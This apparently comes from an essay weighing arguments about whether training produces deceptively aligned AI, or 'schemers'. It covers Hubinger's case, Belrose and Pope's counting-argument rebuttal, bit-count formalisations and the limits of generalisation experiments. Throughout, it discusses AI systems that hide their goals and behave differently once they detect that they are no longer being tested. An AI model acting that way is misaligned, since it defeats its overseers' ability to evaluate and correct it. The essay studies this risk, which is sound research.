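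Hubinger doubts that a bias towards speed would help much. He cites a translation experiment in which test loss was worst at about the size where the network first fitted its training data. If the smallest network that fits generalises badly, he argues, developers will not want a strong preference for little computation. He uses the number of weights as a stand-in for computation, but the two correspond only loosely.

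Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but expects deception by default whether path dependence is high or low. His forecast therefore doesn't depend on whether training behaves like sampling, but his reasons do, and so do the objections that matter. Robert Kirk raised one objection for each case in a comment on the talk. Extending a goal over time may not be a simple change, because the system must first be able to represent the distant future and plan for it. A deceptive system also needs a representation of the training objective, and a way of referring to it, to work out how to behave. An aligned system could use that same reference as its goal, which would make its goal about as simple.

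### What does a counting argument count?

As a first approximation to simplicity, Hubinger counted essentially one way for a model to have exactly the intended goal, several ways to point to it, and an enormous number of other long-term goals. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses a similar argument and calls deceptively aligned systems "schemers". In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise.

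Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that fit all the training problems is therefore

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

which has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. Counting functions predicts that the network will fail on new sums, yet it generalised. Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD does nothing like picking uniformly among the functions that fit.

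This is the same error as in the old remark that most perfect fits overfit, and the parody refutes any argument that counts every function equally. A reply posted under the essay accepts this but denies that it applies to the argument about goals, because more weight settings produce a simple function than a complex one. Experiments on the parameter-function map suggest that counting settings predicts that networks generalise, so the parody would not refute a count of settings that favoured schemers.

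Another reply is that counting and simplicity are equivalent, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free. Suppose random bits specify a system, and describing the intended goal takes h bits. A system with that goal then has probability 2^(−h). Suppose also that scheming takes m extra bits of machinery, which works with any long-term goal. The probabilities of all possible goals add up to at most 1, so schemers have a total probability of at most 2^(−m).

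If h is 30 and m is 20, schemers can be up to 1,024 times as probable as systems with the intended goal. If m is 40, they are at least 1,024 times less probable. The number of possible goals is the same in both cases, so it can't by itself show which kind of system is more probable. The dispute is about the sizes of h and m. Hubinger in effect takes m to be small, because he assumes that any capable system already has the planning machinery. Kirk objects that h may be small too. Hubinger says it is unclear how many bits separate the two kinds of system, and that a gap of 10 bits would need a far milder remedy than one of 10,000.

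Belrose and Pope have other objections that still apply when the argument is about weights instead of functions. They reject the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some. Their reason is that its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. They also deny that networks have a separate slot for a goal. On their view, a network learns many habits of behaviour, which people afterwards summarise as a "goal". If so, training would have no goal to draw at random, and the split into h and m would describe nothing in the network.

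They add that inductive biases probably count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on subtle signs that it is no longer being tested. This argument is reasonable but weak, because a function can vary slowly over most inputs and still change abruptly in a few places. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems at 0.1% or less. Hubinger gave about 90% for deceptive alignment eventually arising if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, though he asked people not to take his figures too seriously.

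*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a position between them, using Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one randomly picks the chord's two endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. The right answer depends on how the chord is drawn. The post argues that a count of goals has the same defect, and recommends studying the process that selects them.

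For neural networks, that process is training, so the relevant probability is P_OPT. It is still an open question whether the easier quantity, P_B, can stand in for it. A commenter on the post proposes counting all the weight settings of a vast language model and expects only a vanishing fraction of the superintelligent ones to be friendly. The post's author replies that most DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would presumably give it no legs, yet evolution repeatedly produced legs. A selection process can therefore make an outcome common even if it is rare among all the possibilities. The commenter's count also leaves out the effect of the training data.

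### From test images to new situations

Mingard and colleagues' experiments are weaker support for either side than they might seem, because the team identified each function only by its labels on a small test set, usually 100 images from the same source as the training images. A behaviour that appears on one input in a million has about a one in 10,000 chance of showing up in such a test, and a behaviour that depends on conditions absent from the source cannot show up. A schemer and an honest system that gave the same labels on the test images would count as one function. P_SGD could therefore match P_B exactly on those images while the two differed on everything alignment researchers want to predict. The guarantees for random sampling have the same limit, because they bound the error only on inputs from the training distribution.

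The simplicity in those experiments is also very different from the simplicity in Hubinger's argument. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured how well a string of 128 labels compresses. We can't infer from this how many weights a network needs to represent "coins for all time", or whether it would represent a goal separately.

Researchers could extend the method to new conditions on a small scale. Hubinger describes a network that is trained to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. He says such networks always classify by colour. Researchers could train thousands of copies, record their labels on both swapped and ordinary images, and compare the frequencies with those of random networks that fit the same training data. If the random networks also classified by colour, the architecture and initialisation would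 be enough to explain the preference, but if they split evenly between colour and shape, the preference would have to come from the optimiser.

The result would still depend on the data. In a comment on the talk, Alex Turner attributed a related preference, for texture over shape in photographs, to training on small random crops, which preserve texture but not shape. With more natural crops, he wrote, networks learn to use shape. Similarly, according to a comment under Belrose and Pope's essay, moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training games was enough to make the game-playing network seek the coin instead of the right-hand edge. That counts against the idea that networks pick arbitrarily among the goals that fit their training. It is weaker evidence about a system that understands its training, since such a system could pass the games with a moved coin whatever its goal.

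Predicting the behaviour of large AI systems is also harder because developers train them in stages. Fine-tuning starts from weights shaped by earlier training, so the random-weight prior P(f) no longer describes the starting point. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) treats initial weights as a source of bias separate from the architecture. In a fine-tuned system, those weights carry the effects of the earlier data and optimiser. These effects can matter later even when they seem unimportant at first. For example, language models pretrained with Muon and AdamW differed in how much they forgot during fine-tuning. A prediction based on the architecture's prior would therefore have to account for the training history too, which is much of the work the sampling view was supposed to avoid.
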